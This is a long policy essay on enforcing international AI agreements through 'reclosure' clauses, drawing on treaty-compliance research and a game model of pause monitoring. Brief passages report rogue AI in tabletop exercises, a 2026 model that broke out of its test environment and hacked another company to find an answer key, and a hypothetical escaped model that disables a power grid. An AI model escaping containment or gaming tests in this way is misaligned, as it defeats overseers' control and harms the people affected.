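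An AI agreement would produce many unintended breaches. Suppose a company trains a model just under the compute limit, then runs a second large computation to generate data for improving it. Its government could honestly believe that the second computation doesn't count toward the limit. A small country might lack the engineers to audit its licensed laboratory. Both governments would probably fix the problem once someone explained it, and neither case would justify a reclosure.

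Unlike some violations, building a hidden data centre would have to be deliberate. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, attribute the huge American and Chinese investments in AI to its potential to amplify a state's power. That potential would also tempt a government to cheat.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to the Chayeses in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states may comply so often because most treaties require little beyond what states would have done anyway. They called a treaty "deep" if it made states depart far from what they would otherwise have done. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by breaking it while others comply, and the heavier the punishment needed to deter cheating.

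The obligations under a snapback clause can go from slight to severe in a day. Until someone triggers the clause, a newcomer that respects its limits has nothing extra to do, but afterwards it must shut down an industry. Ten years of perfect compliance with a staged opening would therefore be weak evidence that anyone would comply with its reversal. The essay *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a conditional treaty that would limit development only when serious threats arise. Governments might sign such a treaty readily because those limits might never apply, but we would learn little from their signatures about what they would do if they did.

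An accused state's response would depend mostly on whether it had ordered the violation. A government whose company had broken the rules without its knowledge would lose little by complying. But a government that had built a secret project, and thought itself close to a decisive lead, would have strong reasons to deny the charge and keep going. Other states would need locks, sanctions or force to stop it.

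### The governments that must act first

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty must be self-enforcing because there is no world government to enforce it. Each state must do better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. The states expected to punish a violator must also do better by punishing it than by ignoring the violation, or nobody will believe the threat.

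Barrett's main success story is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, so staying out meant losing markets. Members had their own reason to enforce the restrictions, because production might otherwise have moved to non-members.

A government would have less reason to trigger a reclosure, because doing so would damage its own AI companies and might provoke retaliation, while every country would gain the added safety whether or not it had acted. Each government would therefore prefer that another send the notice. The same reluctance weakens a government's threat to destroy its own data centres, though it would be less strong here because a reclosure leaves the chips intact.

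States would probably delay a reclosure. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the AI Futures Project had run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems during a race to superintelligence. He said the players acting as presidents often let the situation get out of hand, then reversed completely after a specific shock, such as an AI escaping from its data centre. They then cooperated to shut things down, but usually too late.

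### Newcomers that kept the rules

Governments whose developers had done nothing wrong would be the hardest to persuade. An example with invented numbers shows what they might weigh. Suppose frontier development is worth $10 billion a year to a newcomer country. If it refuses to close, the others cut off its chip supply and its access to the project's models, which costs it $6 billion a year. It expects the ban to last five years.

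Refusing would then cost $30 billion in all, while closing would cost $10 billion for each year the closure lasted. Complying would be cheaper for the newcomer only if it expected to reopen within three years. Two temporary closures described earlier, the American pause on virus research and China's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, lasted more than three years.

If several newcomers refused to close and traded chips and models among themselves, exclusion might cost each of them only $3 billion a year. Closing would then be worthwhile only if it lasted less than 18 months. The first refusal would lower the cost of the second, so a few countries that doubted the evidence could cause the whole reclosure to fail. They could also dispute the notice's validity, as Russia and China did over Iran, to avoid admitting that they were breaking a rule.

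A single holdout could undo much of the benefit of a reclosure. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Newcomers that complied would see their rivals steadily gaining on them.

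Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. The coalition could offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions on states that stayed out. This is plausible for countries that have not yet built a frontier industry, because they would give up only the prospect of one, but less plausible for countries that already have one.

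Some of those countries could also retaliate. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. A threat to cut off a newcomer's chips would be empty if the newcomer controlled part of the supply.

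### The project that would gain

The project's members seem the easiest to persuade, since a reclosure would give them back their monopoly. But they might close the field without good reason, or fail to reopen it afterwards. If newcomers thought the project would keep the field closed indefinitely, then by the calculation above they would do better to refuse.

Members' interests would also differ. A government with a small share in the project and a large AI company of its own could lose more from the closure than it gained. Friedman argues that the United States and China have no obvious terms they could both accept. Washington would dislike a deal that let China catch up, and Beijing would see one that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. A reclosure would immediately revive this dispute, because the project's voting shares would then determine who controlled all lawful frontier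 AI.

James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) explains why governments might bargain over such terms for years before signing anything. States have to agree on which deal to make before they can enforce it. If they expect to interact for a long time, the threat of future retaliation makes cheating less attractive. But the same expectation makes good terms more valuable, so each side has more reason to hold out for them, which can make an agreement harder to reach.

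Fearon's reasoning implies that a reclosure clause would be hardest to negotiate if governments expected it to work. They would haggle over votes in the project, the return baseline and the definition of a trigger, because these terms would matter enormously if the field ever closed. They could sign a vague clause sooner, but they would then have the same arguments during the emergency. Bargaining would resume over the terms of reopening, when delay would hurt the newcomers more than the project's members.

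The strongest member could reassure others by making sacrifices first. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now wished Plan A had shown the United States regulating its own companies before approaching China, because Beijing would take the talks more seriously if Washington had already made a sacrifice. In a reclosure, newcomers would have more reason to believe the danger was real if the leading members' private companies stopped first.

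### How long an answer can take

Governments willing to respond to a violation must also do so in time. Gan uses a model from November 2026 to try to estimate how much time they have and what they would give up by using it. In the model, a leader and a follower have both agreed to pause frontier development. If one secretly resumes work and the other finds out, the other restarts its own programme. This is a model of a pause that ends in a race, so its results need some adapting before they apply to a reclosure.

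In the baseline, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to close the gap.

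Compute keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the baseline. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so that speed doubles every year. A secret project that starts later therefore moves faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two.

A response to cheating works only if the leader can detect the cheating and react before the follower catches up. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and the leader notices ten months later, the leader is already behind. If the cheating had started at the beginning of the pause, the leader could have noticed ten months later and still responded in time.

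### What it would take to deter a cheat

Besides catch-up time, Gan's model covers whether both governments would prefer to cooperate, given the cost of monitoring. Gan assigns each country a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for full strategic control. The two countries split the 4 equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

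| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each would do better still by cheating undetected. If monitoring lets the leader catch the follower in time, both race and the follower's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the follower has a 32 percent chance of being caught, its expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying. If the chance is higher, complying is better.

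Monitoring produces findings at random times, at an average monthly rate that the governments choose and pay for. To reach a 32 percent chance of a finding within the response window, that rate multiplied by the window's length in months must be at least 0.383, so halving the window doubles the required rate. The 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2 ÷ 1.5, where 2.2 is the value of cheating undetected and 1.5 is the value of a mutual pause, both measured as the gain over a race.

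Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so neither will accept a monitoring burden above 1.5. Gan sets the burden at 27 for a rate of one finding a month, so the highest rate either would accept is 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the critical window, 6.89 months. If the catch-up time is shorter than that, monitoring good enough to deter cheating is a greater burden than the pause is worth.

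| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No, a race is worth 1.0 |

Voluntary cooperation can no longer be sustained once the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to month 31.8. After that, this version of the game no longer applies, because a cheat could not catch up before the 36-month pause ends. Doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. At the original cost, cooperation can be sustained until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it.

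Deterrence in this sense is weak. At the minimum rate of monitoring, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would accept. Governments that feared a catastrophe from a single violation would want the odds of successful cheating to be far lower than the model allows.

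These results depend on assumed payoffs. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and calls the other national values illustrative. Small changes in the payoffs can change the results. If the leader expected 60 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the limit would fall to month 2.9. The model also treats any overtaking as decisive. Yet in the baseline simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the waiting leader, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting on schedule.

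### From restarting to reclosing

The window would also shrink during a staged opening, because newcomers would be adding chips. A reclosure procedure that was fast enough in the first year could be too slow in the third, even if no developer had visibly gained on the project.

Slow procedures reduce how long the agreement can last. Gan finds that a one-month delay between detection and response brings the limit forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it forward to month 10.9. The Iran procedure took up to 65 days. On these assumptions, copying its timetable would shorten a possible nineteen-month pause by roughly eight months.

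There is even less time to respond to a violation when the parties are nearly equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies only on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months if it breaks the pause at the start and in 2.37 months if it does so after a year. In the second case, a 65-day procedure would leave about a week to detect the violation. Each stage of an opening would make the parties more equal.

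Unlike the paused leader, the project could keep working during the opening. In Gan's baseline, a leader that puts 0.86 percent of its compute into capability research never falls behind, because the follower's research is so slow. But that leader is left with almost no time to respond, and a newcomer with more compute than the baseline follower would be harder to stay ahead of.

The response in the model does not carry over to a reclosure. A government can restart its own programme alone, and in the model it gains by doing so. To reclose the field, governments have to make others stop. The two-country game has no third parties, so it cannot predict whether a compliant newcomer would accept a closure caused by someone else. It also assumes that control is divided the same way in a pause as in a race, whereas a reclosure would shift control towards the project.

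If the risk of catastrophe in a race rises from 40 to 50 percent and everything else in the baseline stays the same, a race becomes less attractive, so each country will pay more for monitoring. The critical window then shrinks from 6.89 to 4.93 months, which extends the agreement's life. But above about 53 percent, a country that catches its rival cheating would do better to wait than to join the race, so its threat to restart is no longer credible. Gan reports the same problem when using the scenario's own risks, under which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. In that case, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can hold only from then until month 10.4.

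Threatening to close the field in response to a violation is in one respect more believable than threatening to race, because frightened governments would want to close it anyway.

### An even chance of lasting ten years

According to Friedman, Plan A's forecasters estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that the US–Chinese deal they propose would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6 percent a year, or 28 percent over five years.

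No such deal has ever existed, so its failure rate can only be forecast. Astral Codex Ten, whose writer worked on the scenario but was giving a personal opinion, draws on other treaties. The nuclear arms treaty START and its successor, New START, held for a few decades before the second expired in 2026. The Iran deal "barely made it two years" before the American withdrawal. These lifespans differ so much that they are compatible with almost any estimate near the middle.

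Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours how a breakdown might happen. Tensions rise over AI or something unrelated, and the two governments stop showing each other their research. Each then suspects the other of racing and starts racing too. The exclusive project would be vulnerable to the same sequence, and more so if its own members quarrelled.

The annual average probably makes a reclosure clause look more reliable than it is. Governments would need the clause just after a violation or an accident, when the agreement was already under strain and far more likely to fail than in a quiet month. The risk also accumulates over a long opening. At a 6 percent chance of failure each year, an agreement that spent five years in its exclusive phase and ten more opening up would have less than a 40 percent chance of lasting to the end.

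### What governments have done about chips

American controls on AI chips offer some evidence of how long a government will maintain a restriction that costs its companies money. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the idea of governing AI through compute, and describes a widespread belief in Washington that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. People who believed that should have been willing to accept considerable losses to keep the controls.

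US export controls on AI chips changed direction repeatedly in 2025. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January, and the Trump administration scrapped it in May, two days before companies had to comply. In April the Trump administration began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier limits on sales to China. By July it had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, in return for 25 percent.

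Lobbying and trade talks drove these reversals, not a finding that the chips had become less dangerous. The case is not a close match for a reclosure, since the controls restrained a rival's developers and left American ones free. That should have made the controls easier to maintain, yet the government dropped one after three months, so it may not keep a restriction on its own companies for three years.

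When the H20 became available again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Friedman writes that the Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its own security, to economic growth and to a modern military. Each time a supplier withdraws access and restores it, the customer has more reason to find another source. A reclosure, or even the threat of one, would give newcomers under a staged opening the same reason to look elsewhere.

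A restriction can stay in force while smugglers evade it. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A government that wanted to evade a reclosure could announce full compliance and do little about companies that bought chips on the black market.

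### Promises without a text

The United States and China have reached a few understandings about AI, mostly where they had to give up little. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed building on this agreement with an official dialogue about military AI.

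Shared fear may have helped the United States and China reach their agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US China relations in the next 5 years*, R. David Edelman recalls that serious defence officials in both capitals had been nearly convinced that the other side was putting AI in or near its nuclear command systems. He sees the episode as a rare hopeful sign. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, however, the agreement was shallow, because neither government seems to have wanted to give a computer control of its missiles in the first place.

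Before the talks of September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned against expecting a treaty. It urged the two governments to share their concerns about losing control of AI models and to start discussing how to moderate the pace of development. The talks produced the incident channel described earlier but no limit on pace.

The November summit produced an even vaguer agreement. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The Chayeses counted unclear wording among the main causes of breaches. Without a published text, either government could act as it liked and still say that it had kept its word.

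These exchanges are evidence that both leaders recognise some common dangers and are willing to say so in public, but not that either would shut down a data centre. A reclosure would require both governments to agree within weeks on what had happened and who must stop, and they have not yet publicly agreed on what their new channel is for.

### After a frightening incident

Fear could change most of these calculations. A treaty's depth depends on what states would do without it. If a rogue AI had just shut down a country's power grid or killed thousands of people, many governments would want to halt their own developers whatever the treaty required. They would mainly worry that others might continue developing AI. A reclosure clause would then only have to reassure each government that the rest were stopping too, which is much easier than forcing it to act against its interests.

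A government that loses control of its own AI is likely to be among the first victims. Even selfish leaders who understood that would have good reason to stop, and to help inspectors confirm that their rivals had stopped. Semafor compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed for the sake of humanity, but compliance would not require unusual virtue.

What is politically feasible can also change quickly. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know what is feasible today but are poor at predicting what will be feasible in a few years, and that governments have often done the opposite of what they promised two years earlier. In three or four of his group's exercises, players agreed to shut down AI progress and followed through, closing the vast majority of the world's data centres and setting up an international consortium to decide how to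 proceed. Each time, they were responding to a rogue AI loose on the internet.

That outcome looks a lot like a reclosure, and it happened without a clause prepared in advance. Governments might manage it sooner if a procedure, a baseline and inspectors were already in place. The newcomers would also weigh the decision differently, because a country that expected its own AI to turn against it would no longer count the whole value of its frontier industry as a loss.

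The exercises are weak evidence that states would comply. Only three or four of about 100 games included a shutdown, the players were not heads of government, and the organisers ran out of time before the outcome was clear. In those games, fear led the United States and China to shut down the projects others could see, but one or both kept a secret project running on smuggled chips.

The fear would also have to last. In roughly two of the exercises that began with a US–Chinese slowdown, governments restricted compute for several years but learned little about safety. A new administration then took over, and the players who had accepted the restrictions were no longer in office to defend them. The new administration lifted the restrictions, and the game ended with misaligned AI in control.

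Real incidents have so far fallen well short of catastrophe. In 2026 an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. The Center for American Progress cited recent rogue AI incidents as a reason for the September talks. Such incidents may have helped bring about talks between the two governments, but neither government closed any frontier AI development in response.

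Compliance would be harder still if a more efficient algorithm let both governments run superintelligence on machines small enough to hide. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter asked what would keep a deal stable in that case. Each government would have to be so convinced of the danger that it refused to run the system even though the other might be doing so in secret. The commenter thought this was possible, but that it would take much more conviction than joining a deal whose violations inspectors could detect.

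## How would a written AI clause perform, and are there better designs?

The wording of a reclosure clause determines what happens while governments are arguing. No government has published one, so the clause below and the agreement containing it are invented. In this agreement, nine governments run the international project through a council. Its decisions need six votes, and the United States and China each have a veto. The council has licensed 20 newcomer companies, some of them American and some Chinese, to train frontier models up to a fixed limit.

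1. Any of the nine governments may notify the council that a developer has exceeded its limit, that a frontier model has caused a grave incident, or that inspectors have lost access to a site. The notice must name the developer or site and give reasons.
2. Within 24 hours, all licensed developers stop starting new frontier training runs. The developer named in the notice also halts any run in progress and lets inspectors seal the model weights.
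3. Inspectors report their findings by day 7.
4. By day 14, the council votes on whether to keep the licences in force. It may leave named developers out of that decision. If it adopts no decision, all the licences end at midnight. The government that sent the notice may withdraw it before then.
5. After a reclosure, only the project may train frontier models. Newcomers may go on running models that inspectors have already approved.
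6. Within 30 days of a reclosure, inspectors publish the tests that a developer must pass. A developer that passes gets its licence back after ten days unless the council votes to refuse it.
7. Inspectors start work before the council issues the first licence. The governments pay two years of their costs in advance, and their mandate lasts until the council votes to end it.

The reversed vote in paragraph 4 takes 14 days, less than a quarter of the time the Iran procedure could take. In Gan's example of two nearly equal countries, a government that broke a year-old pause would catch up in about 72 days. Subtracting the 14 days for the vote leaves the others about 58 days to notice the breach.

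Paragraph 7 responds to the vetoes that ended the mandate of the UN's expert panel on Iran. Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, points out that Russia also ended the similar panel on North Korea, which had reported Russia's own violations. Under paragraph 7, a government under investigation could not stop the inspectors on its own, though it could refuse to pay once the two years of funding ran out.

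### Three cases, day by day

| Day | Undeclared training run | Grave incident, no rule broken | Unrelated quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power readings suggest that a company is training a model in a data centre meant for serving customers. A government sends notice. | A licensed model escapes its test environment and shuts down a power grid. A government sends notice. | During a tariff dispute, one government accuses a company in the other country of exceeding its limit. |
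| 1 | The company halts the run. The other 19 cannot start new ones. | The same freeze applies, but copies of the model keep running. | None of the 20 companies can start a new run. |
| 3 | Inspectors repeat some of the logged work and get different results. | The developer hands over its records. | Inspectors find nothing unusual. |
| 7 | Inspectors report that the company used five times its limit and that they have no evidence against the others. | Inspectors report no breach and no known cause. Four companies use the same training method. | Inspectors report no breach. |
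| 10 | The company's government looks for votes to protect it. | Governments disagree about the danger. | The accuser offers to withdraw its notice in return for lower tariffs. |
| 14 | The council keeps the other 19 licences. | A draft to keep the licences gets four votes, and the field closes. | Eight governments vote to keep the licences. If the accuser has a veto, the field closes anyway. |

The clause works best against the undeclared run. Suppose the company behind it is Chinese. Under an ordinary vote, Beijing could veto any penalty. Under the clause, a veto would end every licence, including those of China's other companies, so Beijing has a reason to accept a penalty on one company to keep the others' licences. Levine similarly expected the threat of a full snapback to make hesitant Security Council members negotiate.

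This bargain fails if either veto-holder prefers a full closure. Washington, for example, might veto the same draft to restore the project's monopoly, which would penalize 19 companies that had broken no rule. The freeze would also come too late if the offender had already copied out the weights. And because the freeze doesn't stop other companies' current runs, a company that heard about the notice in advance could start a long run the day before it was issued.

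After the power-grid incident, the governments stop further training without proving that anyone was at fault, which is the main advantage of a default that favours closure. But the clause restricts training, and the immediate danger comes from a model that already exists. Paragraph 2 should therefore also let inspectors order the developer to switch off the model, although this would not affect copies outside the developer's control.

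The project's exemption is another weakness. If the project uses the same training method as the four companies, it could cause the next incident while everyone else is closed, so it should have to stop using the method too. Paragraph 6 also depends on inspectors knowing enough by day 44 to write a test. If they still cannot explain the incident, it would be sensible to readmit the 16 companies that do not use the method and keep the other four closed.

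The clause performs worst in the tariff quarrel. Inspectors clear the accused company within a week, but a veto-holder can ignore their finding and close the field. An accuser without a veto can do almost as much damage by sending another notice on day 15, and could keep the freeze in place permanently with 26 notices a year. The right to withdraw a notice is useful when the parties settle a real complaint, but it also lets the accuser demand concessions in return for ending the freeze.

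### Three other designs

If closure were the default, every licence would lapse on 1 January unless the council renewed it. If inspectors discovered the undeclared run on 10 January, the company could keep its licence for almost a year. The same delay would follow the power-grid incident. In the tariff quarrel, a veto-holder could block renewal every December by withholding its consent.

A fixed expiry date would also change behaviour before it arrives. Finke warns that if developers expect limits on AI to expire, they will prepare for a burst of development, and lobbyists will have a deadline to organise around. If permissions expired instead, companies would probably hurry to finish their largest training runs beforehand. Monthly renewal would cut the average wait between a violation and the next expiry to about two weeks, but it would give a veto-holder 12 opportunities a year to demand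 concessions.

Graduated suspension would let inspectors suspend one developer on a first alarm, then confirm or lift the suspension within seven days. They could also lower the limit for everyone to the previous stage of the opening. The council could cancel either measure, but only with six votes and no veto. The draft by Scher and colleagues also includes a range of responses, from extra monitoring to the surrender of hardware and calls for sanctions, but these apply only after its Executive Council has found a violation.

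Under graduated suspension, the company behind the undeclared run would stop on day 1 and the other 19 would carry on. In the quarrel, the accused company would lose a week at most. After the incident, inspectors could suspend the four companies that share a method, or lower the limit if they thought the danger came from the model's capability. Lowering it would not remove more capable models already trained, so inspectors would have to seal those as well.

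This design depends heavily on the inspectors, who would face pressure from governments and companies with much to lose. It is weakest against a government that expels them. Suspending one company would do little to stop a violation run by its government.

An ordinary vote to reclose would do no harm in the tariff quarrel, because the accuser would need the support of five other governments and both veto-holders. After a frightening incident, the council might act within days, as the Security Council did when it restored sanctions on Haiti. But the council would probably do nothing about the undeclared run if the company's government had a veto.

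| Design | Who can bring about a closure | Who can prevent it | Speed | Harm of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model clause | Any government can start a freeze. The United States, China or any four governments can then close the field. | The accuser, by withdrawing its notice, or a council decision with six votes and no veto | Freeze in 1 day, closure in 14 | All 20 companies lose up to 14 days, or their licences if the vote fails |
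| Licences lapse unless renewed | The United States, China or any four governments | A council decision with six votes and no veto | Up to a year | None until the renewal date, then possibly all 20 licences |
| Graduated suspension | Inspectors, for one developer or one capability level | A council decision with six votes and no veto | 1 day | One company loses up to 7 days, or all lose the latest stage |
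| Ordinary vote to reclose | Six governments, including the United States and China | The United States, China or any four governments | No deadline | None unless most governments believe it |

Developers lose much less time to the freeze than to the closure that may follow. In the earlier illustration, a single check on 20 developers produced 0.4 false alarms a year. If each one froze all 20 companies for 14 days, they would lose 112 company-days a year, or 1.5 percent of their time. That is an upper limit, since runs in progress could continue. Under graduated suspension, the loss would be 2.8 company-days. A mistaken closure that lasted a year would take 7,300 company-days.

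These figures support combining graduated suspension with the reversed vote. The council would hold that vote only if inspectors reported that the danger extended beyond the suspended developer, or that a government had prevented them from finding out whether it did. The power-grid incident would reach the council within a week, but the undeclared run and the tariff quarrel never would, so neither veto-holder could use them to reverse the opening.

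### Would governments open sooner if they could reverse it?

The closest research on this question is about trade agreements. Almost all of these agreements let a government temporarily restore a tariff if imports badly hurt a domestic industry. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) calls such a provision an escape clause, which lets a country suspend a concession without breaking or leaving the agreement. For the project, reclosure would be similar, because its members would be suspending permissions they had granted.

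Their formal model has two identical countries that trade with each other indefinitely. In each period, an unpredictable shock changes how much pressure domestic companies put on their government to block imports. A government can cooperate, cheat, or use the escape clause, which means paying a penalty and returning to cooperation in the next period. Without the clause, a large enough shock eventually makes one government cheat, and cooperation collapses.

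An escape clause lets governments accept a deal without knowing what pressure they will face later. It also makes the first bargain less final, which should reduce the long haggling that Fearon predicted for agreements that states expect to last. Rosendorff and Milner argue that many trade agreements would have been politically impossible without an escape clause. Nearly all trade agreements contain one, which fits this argument but does not show that governments would have refused to sign otherwise.

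Arms control is a less encouraging precedent. Rosendorff and Milner found that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most of the SALT agreements had no provision for temporary suspension. They suggest that governments face fewer sudden domestic pressures over missiles than over trade. Frontier AI would probably be more like trade in this respect, since large companies would lobby to keep the field open and an accident could suddenly turn voters against it.

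In the trade model, each country tolerates the other's use of the clause because it may need the same relief later. In a staged opening, however, a reclosure would benefit the project's members and harm the newcomers. Newcomers would have less reason to tolerate the clause if they could never use it to their own advantage.

An untested clause could also be worse than none, because governments that overestimated its protection might take too much risk. Suppose they value the opening at 10 units and a disaster would do 100 units of harm. If they could not reverse the opening, they should go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below 10 percent. If they believed a clause would avert 80 percent of the harm, they would accept any chance below 50 percent. But if the clause averted only half, opening at a 40 percent risk would do 20 units of harm on average, twice the value of the opening.

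### What newcomers would stand to lose

A newcomer deciding whether to invest would care how likely the field is to close. Suppose the newcomer spends $10 billion on a data centre that will earn $3 billion a year for five years, but nothing after a closure. Ignoring interest, the investment breaks even on average if the chance of closure is about 13 percent a year.

If every false alarm from a single check closed the field permanently, that chance would be 33 percent, and the newcomer could expect to earn $5.3 billion. If a closure required two independent checks to agree, false alarms would add less than 1 percent a year, and expected earnings would be $14.6 billion. In practice, a closed company could still earn something by running approved models, so these figures exaggerate the loss. Even so, investors would care more about how reliable the trigger is than about whether the clause exists.

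The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has found that limited terms often help states cooperate, even though regular renewal might seem even worse for investment. Her *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) reports that most agreements in a random sample of 234 from the UN's treaty collection had an end date. Her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016) gives the share as over 80 percent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

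Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) explains this by uncertainty. States may refuse to commit if events could turn a good bargain into a bad one, and the paper describes a limited term as insurance against that. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that states' existing institutions also influence how long they make their agreements.

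Koremenos's best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which divided exports among producers by quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers were growing quickly and expected to deserve larger quotas later. The agreement's limited term let both sides sign. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the last.

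Newcomers to frontier AI would be in a similar position to the African producers. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become more powerful gives something up when it accepts terms that make it harder to leave. Such a state would rather renegotiate once it is stronger. Newcomers would therefore be reluctant to accept a return baseline fixed for 20 years, and more willing to accept one that governments renegotiated every five years.

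But under the coffee agreement, producers who failed to agree on new quotas all risked losing the high prices that the old ones supported. The AI project's members, by contrast, would get their monopoly back if governments failed to renew the licences. Members could therefore hold out for better terms at each renewal, while newcomers with expensive data centres could not. Regular renegotiation would suit the quotas and the baseline better than the licences.

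An annual licence could expire before a newcomer had trained anything, since the fastest gigawatt-scale AI data centre is planned to take 12 months to build, according to Finke. A five-year licence that inspectors could suspend for violations would give investors more certainty.

### Making misuse expensive

In Rosendorff and Milner's analysis, an escape clause needs a penalty for using it. Without one, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement means little. If the penalty is too high, they abandon the agreement when a severe shock arrives. The model clause has no penalty, which is why the tariff quarrel goes so badly.

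The record of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, is consistent with this. A government that used GATT's escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation. Governments invoked the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they used antidumping duties, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. They also avoided the clause by pressing other countries into "voluntary" export limits.

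Trade negotiators eventually concluded that the official escape clause had become too burdensome to use. When they created the World Trade Organization, they banned voluntary export limits and barred retaliation during the first three years of an escape. Drafters of an AI clause face the same problem. If sending a notice is too burdensome, a worried government will use means that don't involve inspectors or a council, such as chip export controls or an order like the one that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

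The cost should therefore fall mainly on governments that make false accusations. Suppose a 14-day freeze costs each of the 20 companies $2 million a day, or $560 million in all, and the accuser must pay that total if inspectors find that its notice had no reasonable basis. An honest government that is only half sure of its evidence might face a 5 percent chance of such a finding, for an expected cost of $28 million, while one that invented its evidence might face a 90 percent chance, for an expected cost of $504 million.

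Money alone would not stop a government that hoped to gain billions from a tariff dispute. Drafters could also

- freeze the accuser's own newcomers a day before everyone else's
- cap the number of notices, as Scher and colleagues cap surprise inspections at 20 a year in any one country
- forbid a government to withdraw its notice until inspectors have reported, so that it cannot sell the withdrawal
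- suspend its right to send notices for two years after a baseless one.

None of these would help if the accuser could veto its own penalty. Scher and colleagues would let any party complain that another has misused its right to attack AI facilities, and would require the attacker to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping. But the attack would be reviewed by an Executive Council whose two initial members are the governments most able to carry out such an attack. A penalty for misuse would have to take effect automatically when inspectors found misuse, unless a vote cancelled it.

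The veto is the hardest part. The council could ignore an accuser's veto when inspectors have found no breach, so that closing the field would take a second veto or four withheld votes. Washington and Beijing would dislike this rule when they were the accusers but value it when their own companies were accused. That is the closest the clause comes to the reciprocity in the trade model.

### Using the right before it is lost

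The Iran case suggests that an expiry date pushes governments to act. In *Iran nuclear*, a letter to the UN, the French, British and German foreign ministers said that more than 60 IAEA reports over six years had documented Iran's departures from the deal (Barrot, Lammy and Wadephul, 2025). Their governments had kept the sanctions lifted throughout. Ten weeks before the power to restore them expired, the ministers wrote that they could not let the Security Council's decisions lapse without a new agreement.

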